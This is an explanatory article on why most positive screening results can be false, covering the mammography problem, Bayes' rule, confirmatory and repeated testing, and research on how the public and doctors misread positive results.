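# How people interpret a positive medical test when most positives are false

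## Why most positive results can be false

Medical screening means testing people who feel well to find disease early. A health service invites a whole group, such as women over 50, to take a *screening test* such as a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. People who test positive then need further examination, often including a *confirmatory test*, which is a second and usually more accurate test. Because very few people in a screened group have the disease when tested, and no screening test is perfect, most positive results can be false even if the test gives nine in ten people the right result.

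People who receive such a positive result, and many of the doctors who explain it, tend to treat it as close to a diagnosis. Psychologists call this mistake *base-rate neglect*, which means judging the probability of disease from the test result while giving too little weight to how rare the disease is.

### The mammography problem

The standard example uses figures that the American physician David Eddy published in 1982. Binder, Krauss and colleagues gave medical students a version of it in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (2021). In this version, 1% of the women who attend routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. How likely is it that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer?

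These facts are in *percentage format*, meaning they are stated as separate percentages. Binder and colleagues call this the probability format. The facts are easier to follow as *natural frequencies*, which are counts within one imagined group. In a group of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive. Of the 990 women without cancer, 9.6%, or about 95, also test positive.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
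|---|---|---|---|
| Positive mammogram | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Negative mammogram | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

So 103 women get a positive result and 8 of them have cancer. The answer is 7.8%. Most physicians in early studies said 70 to 80%. All the basic measures of a test come from this table:

- The *base rate* is the share of the tested group that has the disease, here 10 of 1,000, or 1%. Epidemiologists also call it the prevalence, and for a single patient doctors speak of the pre-test probability.
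- *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who test positive: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who test negative: 895 of 990, or 90.4%.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the disease who test positive: 95 of 990, or 9.6%. It always equals 100% minus the specificity.
- The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of people with a positive result who have the disease: 8 of 103, or 7.8%.

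Sensitivity and PPV both count the same 8 women, but sensitivity divides them by the 10 women who have cancer, and PPV divides them by the 103 who tested positive. Researchers measure sensitivity and specificity by giving the test to people whose true condition they can establish by a better method, which the LibreTexts chapter *Screening and Diagnostic Testing* calls the "gold standard". They start out knowing who has the disease, whereas a patient knows her test result and wants to know whether she has the disease.

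The positive result still raises the woman's chance of cancer nearly eightfold, from 1% to 7.8%. A negative result changes much less. Hoffrage and Koller (2015), in *Chances and risks in medical risk communication*, point out that a woman who comes to screening hoping for peace of mind could already be 99% sure that she did not have cancer, and a negative mammogram raises that to about 99.8%. They also warn that the 1982 figures do not describe good modern screening, in which specially trained radiologists miss fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms.

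### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imagined women. Balayla (2022), in *Bayesian updating and sequential testing*, derives it by writing one quantity in two ways. The probability that a person both has the disease and tests positive equals the base rate times the sensitivity. It also equals the overall probability of a positive result times the PPV. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by the overall probability of a positive result leaves the PPV alone on one side. Since every positive result is either a true one or a false one, that overall probability is the sum of the two kinds:

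$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

For the mammography problem:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{0.80 \times 0.01}{0.80 \times 0.01 + 0.096 \times 0.99} = \frac{0.008}{0.008 + 0.095} \approx 7.8\%$$

Multiply the top and bottom of the last fraction by 1,000 and the 8 and the 95 come back.

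Using odds makes the calculation shorter. Dividing the sensitivity by the false positive rate gives the test's *likelihood ratio*, which for this mammogram is 0.80 / 0.096, or about 8.3. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by that number. The odds of cancer are 1 to 99 before the test and 8.3 to 99, or roughly 1 to 12, after a positive result. Most positives from this test will therefore be false in any group where the base rate is below about 11%, which is equivalent to odds of 1 to 8.3.

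### The same test in a different group

Suppose the base rate is 10% instead of 1%. Now 100 of the 1,000 women have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the 900 without cancer, 86 also test positive. The PPV is 80 out of 166, or 48%. The test is as accurate as before, but a woman who tests positive is now much more likely to have cancer. This is one reason doctors distinguish screening from diagnostic testing. A mammogram for a woman who has found a lump is a diagnostic test, and cancer is more common among these women than among those being screened.

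*Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (World Health Organization, 2023) reprints a model of 100,000 people in a programme that diagnoses HIV after two positive tests in a row. When 10% of them have the virus, about 9,900 people are correctly diagnosed and about 43 are falsely diagnosed. When 0.5% have it, the correct diagnoses fall to about 490, while the false ones hardly change, at 48. The PPV therefore drops from 99.6% to 91.2%.

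Holding sensitivity and specificity constant while the base rate changes is a simplification. LibreTexts calls them "fixed test characteristics", and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to treat them as stable for practical purposes. But *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* reports simulations in which a test has higher sensitivity, lower specificity and a smaller likelihood ratio in groups where the disease is more common. If mammography behaves like the simulated test, the PPV would be somewhat lower than 48% but still far above 7.8%.

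### Adding a confirmatory test

Suppose the 103 women with positive mammograms take a confirmatory test with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. On average, 7.6 of the 8 with cancer will test positive again, as will 0.95 (1%) of the 95 without cancer. The PPV is now 7.6 out of 8.55, or 89%.

If all 1,000 women took the better test in place of the mammogram, it would give 9.5 true positives and 9.9 false ones, a PPV of 49%. Its PPV is higher after the mammogram because the mammogram has already ruled out 895 healthy women, which raises the base rate among the remaining women to 7.8%. But the two tests in sequence find only 7.6 of the 10 cancers.

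The 89% depends on the two tests' errors being independent, meaning that a healthy woman with a false positive mammogram is no more likely than any other healthy woman to get a false positive on the confirmatory test. If some harmless feature of her body can trigger both tests, more of the 95 women with false positives will test positive again.

HIV testing shows how large this effect can be. Kosack, Shanks and colleagues (2017), in *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*, ran eight rapid tests on blood samples from six African clinics. Among 1,474 samples without HIV, a test called Determine gave 124 false positives and one called Vikia gave 61. If the errors were unrelated, about 5 samples should have been falsely positive on both, but 46 were. A sample that was falsely positive on Determine therefore had a 37% chance of being falsely positive on Vikia, instead of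 the expected 4%. If the 1% in the breast cancer example were 37%, about 35 of the 95 false positives would also be positive on the confirmatory test, and the PPV would be 18% instead of 89%.

That is close to a worst case. The samples included every specimen with an inconclusive result at the clinics, so false positives were probably more common than in ordinary testing, and another pair of tests in the same study shared no false positives. One cause of overlap is that manufacturers sometimes build differently branded tests from the same ingredients. WHO therefore advises countries to check for shared false reactions before they buy. Cameroon did so, and Awoh, Takou and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*, found only one sample in 100 that was falsely positive on two of the eight products they compared. A check of 100 samples could easily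 miss an overlap that affects one person in several hundred.

Repeating the same test is the most doubtful way to confirm a positive result. In theory, a second positive mammogram would raise the PPV from 7.8% to 41%, and four positives in a row would raise it above 95%. Balayla, who derives the general formula, cautions that repeating a test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person reading it, may not count as a new observation. He recommends using a different test where one exists.

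### Two different questions about false alarms

A test's false positive rate is the share of people without the disease who get a false alarm. It sounds like the share of alarms that are false, but the two can be very far apart. In the mammography problem, 95 of the 990 women without cancer get a false alarm, a little under 10%, while 95 of the 103 alarms are false, which is 92%. The false positive rate leaves out the base rate, so a rate of 10% doesn't mean that a positive result is 90% reliable, though someone who learns the rate may well conclude that it does.

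Even very accurate tests have this problem. Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, report on a large trial in England's National Health Service of Galleri, a blood test that looks for signs of many cancers at once. Of 194,095 tests on people without cancer, 864 came back positive, a false positive rate of 0.45%. Those 864 made up 48% of all 1,801 positive results. In the last of three annual rounds, 304 of 561 positives (54%) were false. LibreTexts teaches the mnemonic "SpIN", which says that a positive result on a highly specific test rules the disease in. Galleri's specificity was about 99.5%, but only about 1.5% of those tested had cancer, so a positive result was far from enough to rule it in.

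### Why repeated screening adds up

Screening programmes invite people back every year or two, and each visit is another opportunity for a false alarm. If *p* is the false positive rate of a single test, a healthy person has a chance of 1 − *p* of getting through it without a false alarm. The chance of getting through *T* tests is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *T* times, so

$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1 - (1-p)^T$$

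White and Algeri (2023), in *Estimating the lifetime risk of a false positive screening test result*, applied this formula to eleven diseases, five cancers and six sexually transmitted infections. They pooled 116 studies and estimated that the false positive rate of one mammogram is 4.9%. At that rate, a healthy woman who has ten mammograms has about a 40% chance of at least one false positive. They also estimated the lifetime risk for healthy people who follow all the screening recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel. The risk was 85.5% for women who do not smoke and have no pregnancies, and 38.9% for non-smoking men. It rose to 74.2% for non-smoking men who also chose routine prostate tests.

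The formula assumes that each test is independent of the others. But some people are more prone to false alarms, and when the same people get them repeatedly, fewer people get at least one. Breast density is an example. In *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) studied about 3 million American mammograms. They estimated that over ten years of annual 3D mammography starting in their forties, 31% of women with almost entirely fatty breasts would get at least one false recall, compared with 67% of women with extremely dense breasts. For women as a whole, though, the formula comes close to their model, which does not assume independence. With the 8.2% false recall rate they observed for annual 2D mammograms, the formula gives 57.5% over ten years, and their model gives 56.3%.

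Screening every two years brought that 56.3% down to 38.1%. Local practice also affects the rate. *Risk of breast cancer after false-positive results in mammographic screening* cites a European estimate of 20% for ten screens over twenty years, while the American estimates range from 42% to 61% over ten years. For a common bowel cancer test with 98% specificity, *The cumulative false-positive rate in colorectal cancer screening* calculates that about 18% of people who are free of growths at 50 and attend every two years will have had a false positive by 74.

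### What cultural adaptation means

*Cultural adaptation* here means the changes in habits, rules, language and expectations through which a society learns to treat a positive result as a change in probability rather than a verdict. Medicine starts with a preference for certainty. In *Tolerating Uncertainty*, Simpkin and Schwartzstein (2016) describe the quest for certainty as central to human psychology, and their subtitle asks whether tolerating uncertainty could be the next medical revolution. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* describes the urge to eliminate uncertainty as deeply ingrained in medical culture. In *Embracing Uncertainty*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality tells clinicians that some uncertainty will remain even with the most accurate probability estimates.

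Adaptation could appear in what individuals understand, which depends partly on their *numeracy*, the ability to understand and use numbers. It could also appear in what health services do and say, such as whether they run a confirmatory test before giving a diagnosis and how their letters describe the first result. Or it could appear in what people expect of a test before they take it, since someone who came for a yes or a no will probably take the result as one. Any of these can change without the others. For example, WHO recommends that clinics diagnose HIV only after three different tests in a row are positive. A clinic that follows this rule has adapted to false positives even if its patients don't know what a base rate is.

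## Experiments with word problems

Most of what psychologists know about how people interpret a positive test comes from exercises like the mammography problem. Participants, usually students or members of the public, read a base rate, a sensitivity and a false positive rate, then estimate the probability that a person who tested positive has the disease. Researchers generally count an answer as correct only if it matches or nearly matches the result of Bayes' rule. Participants are given every number, so they can't get the answer wrong because they don't know how rare the disease is.

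### The usual wrong answers

People who get these problems wrong tend to do so in a few recognisable ways. Woike, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2023), in *Heterogeneity of Rules in Bayesian Reasoning*, collected more than 10,000 answers that 4,188 people had given to 106 problems. Bayes' rule and five wrong rules together reproduced 64% of the answers. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, name the rules in a review of the field. Applied to the mammography problem, they give these answers:

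| Rule | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Subtract the false positive rate from 100% | 100% − 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Subtract the false positive rate from the sensitivity | 80% − 9.6% | 70.4% |
| Repeat the base rate | 1% | 1% |
| Multiply the base rate by the sensitivity | 1% × 80% | 0.8% |
| Bayes' rule | 0.8% / (0.8% + 9.5%) | 7.8% |

Someone who answers with the test's sensitivity has treated "80% of women with cancer test positive" as if it meant "80% of women who test positive have cancer". Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. *Toward an ecological analysis of Bayesian inferences* (2015) mentions two explanations. The person may have confused the two statements, or may have judged by resemblance, reasoning that a positive mammogram is what one expects of a woman with cancer, so this woman probably has cancer. Either would lead to an answer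 of 80%, so the answer alone doesn't show which explanation applies.

People who subtract the false positive rate from 100% mistake it for the share of positive results that are false. People who subtract it from the sensitivity have noticed that both figures matter, and treat false positives as a deduction from the test's accuracy. All three rules leave out the base rate, and in this problem they give answers between 70% and 90%.

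The other two wrong rules give answers that are much too low. One is to repeat the base rate, which ignores the positive mammogram. The other is to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity, which is the first step of Bayes' rule, without then dividing by the share of women who test positive.

In *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022) tested whether base-rate neglect was an artefact of the problems that researchers had chosen. They point out that nearly all the earlier evidence came from problems with a very low base rate, a high sensitivity and a low false positive rate. They tried a much wider range of numbers and still found neglect on average. Participants fell into two groups, one that ignored the base rate almost entirely and one that took almost full account of it.

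The answers of the group that neglected the base rate best fitted a model in which people take a weighted sum of the numbers instead of multiplying them, as Bayes' rule requires. *Controlled information integration and bayesian inference* (2015) explains that adding gives the base rate too little weight because the same evidence should change a probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. A positive mammogram should raise the probability of cancer by about 7 percentage points when the base rate is 1%, and by about 38 points when it is 10%. A person who adds the same amount in both cases responds to the base rate, but not nearly enough.

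In data from Woike and colleagues, an adding model best predicted the answers of the group as a whole but failed to predict any single person's answers. Stengard and colleagues modelled each participant separately and did find people who added, but little evidence of simple rules. The data may explain part of this difference, because Woike and colleagues had an average of two or three answers per person, and fitting a model to one person takes many more. Perhaps people who meet a single unfamiliar problem rely on one or two of its numbers, while people who work through a long series learn to weigh all of them. If so, patients may also rely on one or two numbers, since their situation is more like meeting a single problem.

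*Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* (2024) offers a philosophical explanation in which people who are asked how probable the disease is instead judge how strongly the result favours disease over health. A positive mammogram, with a likelihood ratio of 8.3, is fairly strong evidence of cancer, even though cancer remains improbable. The base rate doesn't affect the strength of the evidence, so it would make sense for people to ignore it. The explanation doesn't cover people who give the base rate as their answer.

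### Counts in place of percentages

In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave participants word problems in both percentages and natural frequencies. *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (Cui, Lo and Liu, 2023) reports that 22% answered correctly with percentages and 48% with natural frequencies.

One reason is that counts require less arithmetic. The sensitivity and the false positive rate are percentages of two groups of very different sizes, since there are 99 women without cancer for every woman with it. A reader given percentages has to use the base rate to weight each one by the size of its group before comparing them. The counts 8 and 95 already reflect the sizes of the groups, so the reader can ignore the base rate and divide 8 by their sum, 103. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage therefore argued that it is rational for people who learn from counts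 to neglect the base rate.

Later experiments confirmed the effect but found lower scores. Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs published the standard estimate in a 2017 meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies. On average, about 4% of people solved the problem when it used percentages and 24% when it used natural frequencies. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) describe an earlier version of the analysis in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective*. They searched three databases for experiments comparing the two formats, asked other researchers for unpublished work, and found 30 papers with 90 effects to analyse.

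McDowell and Jacobs also examined whether the advantage of counts over percentages varied with participants' numeracy and education, the way each problem presented its information, and methods such as payment and scoring. The advantage shrank when both versions included a picture and when both used a "short menu", which directly states how many people test positive and how many of those have the disease. According to Fenwick and colleagues, the meta-analysis found that visual aids raised the share of correct answers from 4% to 26% with percentages and from 24% to 47% with counts. Counts kept a lead of about 20 points, but they produced less than twice as many correct answers as percentages with a picture, compared with six times as many without one.

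Results vary widely around these averages. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (2015) reports that managers correctly answered 19.7% of problems stated in percentages and 38.8% of those stated in counts. *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers* (Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich, 2024) mentions an experiment in which almost 90% of highly numerate students solved a short problem about red and green apples.

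In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost 30% of participants who read the information as counts found the right answer, but almost none of those who read it as percentages did. Both groups rated the information about equally useful. A clinic that asked its patients whether they found a leaflet useful could therefore miss that almost none of them had understood it.

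### Why most people still fail with counts

Counts make the problem much easier, but three quarters of people still get it wrong. In *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (2018), Weber, Binder and Krauss examined people's written calculations to find out why. They gave each of 180 students at the University of Regensburg in Germany two problems, one in percentages and one in counts. Most of the students were training to teach mathematics.

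In the count version of one problem, 10 out of 100,000 people are addicted to heroin. All 10 have fresh needle pricks, and so do 190 of the 99,990 people who are not addicted. The task is to find the proportion of people with fresh needle pricks who are addicted, which is 10 out of 200, or 5%. But 49% of the students who received counts converted them to probabilities and tried to use the full formula, while only 18% of those who received percentages converted them to counts.

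| Numbers in the problem | Numbers the student calculated with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | Counts | 61% |
| Counts | Percentages | 9% |
| Percentages | Counts | 53% |
| Percentages | Percentages | 13% |

At these rates, the students who converted counts into percentages gave about 80 of the roughly 115 wrong answers to the count versions. Weber and colleagues explain the habit by the *Einstellung* effect, the tendency to stick with a familiar method when an easier one is available. German schools mainly teach students to calculate with probabilities. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jars. People who had learned a complicated solution kept using it on later puzzles that had a simple one, and many failed a puzzle that only the simple method could solve. Weber and colleagues also suspect that students don't regard counts as proper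 mathematics, but their data can't separate this explanation from habit.

The students chose their own method, so the table does not prove that calculating with counts causes success. A student who saw at once that 10 of the 200 people with needle pricks were addicted had no reason to convert anything. But general mathematical ability doesn't seem to explain the choice. Students training for the academic type of secondary school solved 50% of the problems, against 21% for the others, yet the two groups calculated with counts about equally often, in 32% and 35% of cases.

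The wording of the question may have mattered more. Weber and colleagues deliberately asked for a "proportion", which a student can give as counts or as a probability, whereas most experiments ask "how many" and leave blanks for "__ out of __". People probably convert to probabilities less often when asked for counts. If so, conversion explains a smaller share of the failures in the meta-analysis.

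That explanation is also unlikely for people who never learned the formula. Sirota and his co-authors studied 4,909 British adults in seven experiments, using problems about screening for diabetes and Down syndrome. With wording from earlier research, only 1% to 4% solved the problem when it was stated in counts. In the experiments that also tested percentages, 0.5% to 3.4% solved that version, so counts gave no clear advantage.

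They then rewrote the text and kept the counts. The old version of the Down syndrome problem said in one sentence that a woman carrying an affected child would not be certain to test positive, and in the next that "12 of every 15 such women" would. The new version said in a single sentence that 12 of the 15 women carrying an affected child would test positive. It then said that "In addition to those 12 women", 799 of the remaining 9,985 would also test positive. The question now asked how many women had an affected child "out of the women who got a positive result". With the new wording, between 10% and 28% solved the problem. Across the seven experiments, the odds of a correct answer were 10.6 times as high as with the old wording, compared with the 7.1 that the 2017 meta-analysis found between counts and percentages. The 10.6 estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.6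 to 20.1.

Participants struggled mainly with knowing which numbers to add, not with the arithmetic. In one experiment, 10% of 849 participants solved the word problem, but 86.7% gave the right answer when asked directly for "12 out of (12 + 799)". *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (2026) also attributes the error mainly to how people picture the task. Low motivation may have contributed, since participants in several of the British experiments earned 30 or 40 pence for a three-minute questionnaire. A patient with a real result would presumably try harder.

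Differences in wording also make it hard to compare problems. A calculation by Bayes' rule is the same whatever the subject, and *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (2024) cites several experiments in which the subject made no significant difference. But Sirota and colleagues cite research in which people did worse on medical problems than on others. When the numbers were given as counts, the Regensburg students solved 51% of the heroin problems but only 22% of those about drunk drivers. Weber and his co-authors blame the grammar of the drunk-driver question, which had two relative clauses where the heroin question had one.

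The British experiments also raise a problem for the advice to use counts. Percentages made people too alarmed by a positive result, but counts left many of them thinking it meant almost nothing. Participants who read the old wording in counts mostly repeated the base rate. In the experiment with 849 people, 181 answered "15 out of 10,000", which is the share of all pregnant women who carry an affected child. In the last experiment, the correct answer was 29% and the base rate was 1%. The median error with the old wording in counts was 27.8 points, the error of someone who answers 1%. With percentages it was 47 points, and since nobody can fall that far below 29%, the typical answer was much too high.

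### Why counts help at all

In the early 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, which they called *representativeness*. On this account, people judge how well the evidence fits a typical case of the disease. The fit is the same whether the disease is common or rare, so they ignore the base rate. This predicts that people will give the sensitivity as their answer, as many do. It explains less well why others give the base rate, and it does not by itself explain why people do better with counts.

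Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that human minds are suited to information as people have met it for most of their history, as events that happen one after another. A person who sees many cases can remember how many sick people had a symptom and how many healthy people had it, whereas percentages are a recent invention. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compared the mind to a calculator built for Arabic numerals, which fails when someone enters Roman numerals even though it can do the sum. This school of thought is called *ecological rationality*. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further in 1996 and argued that evolution had produced reasoning mechanisms that take frequencies as input.

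The rival *nested-sets* account holds that counts help because they show which groups lie inside which. The 8 women who have cancer and test positive are part of the 10 who have cancer, who are part of the 1,000. If this is right, anything else that shows the subsets as clearly should help as much, and counts that hide them should not help. Fenwick and colleagues describe the main exchanges in this debate, which has lasted more than twenty years, partly because the two schools agree on much of it. Vittorio Girotto and Michel Gonzalez, among others, showed in 2001 that people also improve when a problem describes a single person's chances, if those chances have the same nested structure. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage replied that critics had confused natural frequencies with frequencies of any kind, and that their own 1995 paper had already given the subsets and the simpler arithmetic as reasons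 for the effect.

Several later results count against a special ability to process counts:

- The psychologist Gary Brase argued that pictures of separate, countable objects should help most, because they resemble real experience. When other researchers made the icons in a diagram more realistic, people did no better. Diagrams helped only when they clarified subsets that the text had left unclear.
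- Some questions ask for a joint probability, such as the chance that a woman both has cancer and tests positive. For these, percentages gave better results than counts in three of five kinds of presentation. In those layouts the percentage was already there to read off, while people with counts had to find and combine two numbers.
- Ayal and Beyth-Marom (2014), in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning*, found that accuracy fell as the number of steps to the answer rose, and improved when the question and the data were in the same format.

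In a 2021 study by Gigerenzer and colleagues, most fourth-grade children found the exact answer when they saw natural frequencies as rows of icons. Children that age have had little or no teaching about probability, which suggests that the reasoning itself comes easily. The nested-sets account explains the result just as well, because icons show subsets very clearly. Natural frequencies always bring visible subsets and shorter arithmetic with them, so the claim that people evolved to reason with them is very hard to test on its own. Both schools would recommend the same numbers for a letter about a test result, so the person writing it doesn't need to settle the question.

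Another way to compare the two accounts is to look at numeracy. If counts suit a natural ability, they should also help people who are bad with numbers. In *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning* (2009), Chapman and Liu gave problems to 342 American college students and found that counts mainly helped those with high numeracy. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets* (2014), Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer made a similar comparison using differences in how people think, and found that people draw on much the same mental resources in both formats. This fits deliberate reasoning about subsets better than an automatic process.

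Brase replies that numerate people are better at turning a written problem into the natural form, after which the natural ability takes over. This protects the theory but gives up the prediction that would have set it apart. Fenwick and her co-authors note that such comparisons are also difficult because almost everyone fails with percentages, which leaves few successes for numeracy to predict. Even so, the people who most need help with numbers may gain least from counts alone. In an experiment by Eric Johnson and Elisabet Tubau, participants with low numeracy succeeded only when both the text and the numbers were as clear as possible.

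### Are word problems a fair test?

Mandel (2014) observes in *The psychology of Bayesian reasoning* that most research on the subject since the 1970s has used a single type of problem, in which the participant reads statistics about an imaginary situation and calculates an answer. In 1996, the psychologist Jonathan Koehler published the best-known critique of this approach. He argued that people seldom ignore base rates completely, and that how much they use them depends on how the task presents them. He also argued that a group's base rate is often not the right starting probability for a particular person, who may differ from the group in ways that matter. He wanted experiments that more closely resembled real decisions.

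Koehler's point about starting probabilities applies less to screening than to diagnostic testing, where the patient may already have a lump. A woman who comes to routine screening without symptoms is, as far as anyone knows, typical of the group apart from known risk factors such as age and family history, so the mammography problem describes her situation fairly well.

A more serious objection is that written problems differ from experience. In the 1960s Ward Edwards and his colleagues showed people evidence piece by piece, for example by drawing coloured chips from a bag. They concluded that people reason roughly as Bayes' rule requires but change their minds too cautiously. In the 1970s researchers turned to written problems and judged people's reasoning much less favourably. Lejarraga and Hertwig argued in 2021 that the change of method could explain much of the change in conclusions.

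Bonnie Armstrong and Julia Spaniol (2017) showed one group of participants a series of individual patients and gave another group a written summary in natural frequencies. The group that saw the patients made better estimates. Christin Schulze and Ralph Hertwig (2021) also found that experience reduces errors such as base-rate neglect. Sirota and his co-authors reply that reading a summary requires people to understand much more text than watching cases does, so part of the difference may come from reading rather than from how people learn probabilities.

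Experience is a poor way to learn the PPV of a test for a rare disease. A patient sees only her own result. If someone observed 100 women taking the mammogram in the example, about 10 would test positive, and on average 0.8 of those would have cancer. In 45% of such groups, no woman with cancer would test positive, and the observer could conclude that every positive is false. To get a reasonable idea of the PPV, the observer would have to follow a thousand women or more and learn what happened to each of them.

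Real patients also rarely receive all three numbers, and they aren't asked to combine them. The experiments show that most people couldn't work out the probability from the facts that medical sources usually publish. They don't show what a person believes after a telephone call from a clinic, or whether she would accept the right answer from someone else. Sirota and colleagues suggest that the simplest solution is to tell patients the probability directly and explain where it comes from. The woman with a positive mammogram would hear that about 1 in 13 women with her result have cancer. Whoever explains the result, usually a doctor or a counsellor, would then have to do the calculation.

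## What doctors and counsellors believe and say

Research on whether doctors can interpret a positive result began in 1978, when Ward Casscells and two colleagues gave 60 health professionals a short problem. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. They asked how likely it was that a person who tested positive had the disease, if nothing was known about the person's symptoms. Of every 1,000 people tested, 1 has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so the answer is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The problem leaves out the test's sensitivity, but this hardly matters, because the 2% assumes that the test finds every case, and a less sensitive test would make the answer even lower.

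Eleven of the 60 got it right, and 27 said 95%.

### The same question for 45 years

Later researchers have reused the question, which makes it the closest thing to a long-running measure of how clinicians interpret a positive test. Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated it at a single American hospital in 2014. In *Can artificial intelligence improve medicine's uncomfortable relationship with Maths?* (2024), Valetopoulou, Williams and Marcus put it to 20 senior doctors, 20 junior doctors and 20 final-year medical students at a specialist hospital in Britain.

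| Study | Correct (2%) | Answered 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Casscells, 1978 | 11 of 60 (18%) | 27 of 60 (45%) |
| Manrai, 2014 | 14 of 61 (23%) | 27 of 61 (44%) |
| Valetopoulou, 2024 | 10 of 60 (17%) | 34 of 60 (57%) |

Seniority made little difference in the 2014 study. According to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, 6 of the 25 attending physicians (fully trained doctors) answered correctly, and the hospital's other staff did no better.

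The 95% comes from subtracting the false positive rate from 100%, a mistake also seen in experiments with the public. The phrase "false positive rate" can't be the main cause, though it may encourage the mistake. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) gave 553 American primary care practitioners a version that instead stated a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%. The median answer was still 95%, and at least three quarters of the practitioners said 95% or more.

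A randomised trial with 1,361 physicians shows more directly that physicians tend to ignore the base rate. All of them read about a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. Five groups were given a base rate of 1%, 2%, 10%, 25% or 95%, for which Bayes' rule gives a chance of disease after a positive result of 50%, 67%, 92%, 97% or more than 99.9%, respectively. A sixth group got no base rate, so the question had no answer for them. The physicians chose from five ranges, each of which was correct for one of the first five groups. In all six groups, between 67% and 82% chose the range from 95% to 99.9%, which is correct only when the base rate is 25%.

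Most of Eddy's physicians in 1982 gave answers to the mammography problem that were close to the sensitivity he had given them. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer later gave diagnostic problems to 48 German doctors with an average of 14 years' experience. When the facts were given as percentages, about 10% of the answers were correct.

In the second stage of the British study, participants saw a correct worked answer from ChatGPT and could change their own. Thirty-six of the 60 did, and 30 of those ended up with the correct answer. Their median confidence rose from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. The other 24 kept their original answers, and at least 14 of these were wrong, since only 10 people had been right at first.

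### Sure of the wrong answer

Doctors who know they are bad at estimating a PPV can look the answer up or ask somebody. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, Lakhlifi, Lejeune and colleagues (2023) tested whether doctors do know this. French-speaking medical students, residents and physicians volunteered for an online quiz. One problem described a COVID-19 antigen test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, in a group where so few people were infected that the PPV was 26%. Participants estimated the PPV and then rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

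Of the 681 who answered, 102 (15%) came within five points of the correct figure. Median confidence was 80. The confidence ratings did carry some information, because people with a wrong answer of no obvious origin averaged 71, against 86 for people who were right. But two particular mistakes felt like knowledge:

| Answer | Share of answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, within 5 points of 26% | 15% | 86 |
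| The sensitivity, about 90% | 38% | 84 |
| The specificity, about 99% | 11% | 93 |
| Any other wrong answer | 36% | 71 |

Participants also said whether they would seek help with such a problem in real life. Of those who answered correctly, 72% would, compared with 75% of those who gave the sensitivity or specificity and 84% of those who gave another wrong answer. Relying on doctors to notice when they need help therefore works better for those who are guessing than for the far larger number who mistake the test's sensitivity or specificity for the answer.

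Knowing the definitions only partly protected people from error. About three quarters of those who took the definition questions picked the correct meaning of PPV from four options, but a third of that group still gave the sensitivity when they had to produce a number. Half of the participants received the problem in counts instead of percentages, which raised correct answers from 9% to 21%. With percentages, 41% gave the sensitivity, compared with 36% with counts, a difference that could be due to chance.

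More than half of the 681 volunteers were students, and nobody checked whether they were clinicians. Lakhlifi and colleagues found that the 73 participants who had advanced training in mathematics or regularly worked in research did no better on this problem than the others, so a lack of statistics courses probably doesn't fully explain the errors.

### Estimates about patients

All of these problems include a base rate, but in a consultation the doctor has to supply one from memory to interpret the test result. The rest of Morgan and colleagues' survey therefore described four patients without any statistics and asked for estimates of each patient's chance of disease before the test, after a positive result and after a negative one.

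One patient was a 45-year-old woman at an annual visit, with no symptoms of breast cancer and no particular risk factors. The median estimate of her chance of cancer was 5% before a mammogram and 50% after a positive one. Morgan and colleagues used the research literature to put the true figures at 0.2 to 0.3% before the test and 3 to 9% after a positive result.

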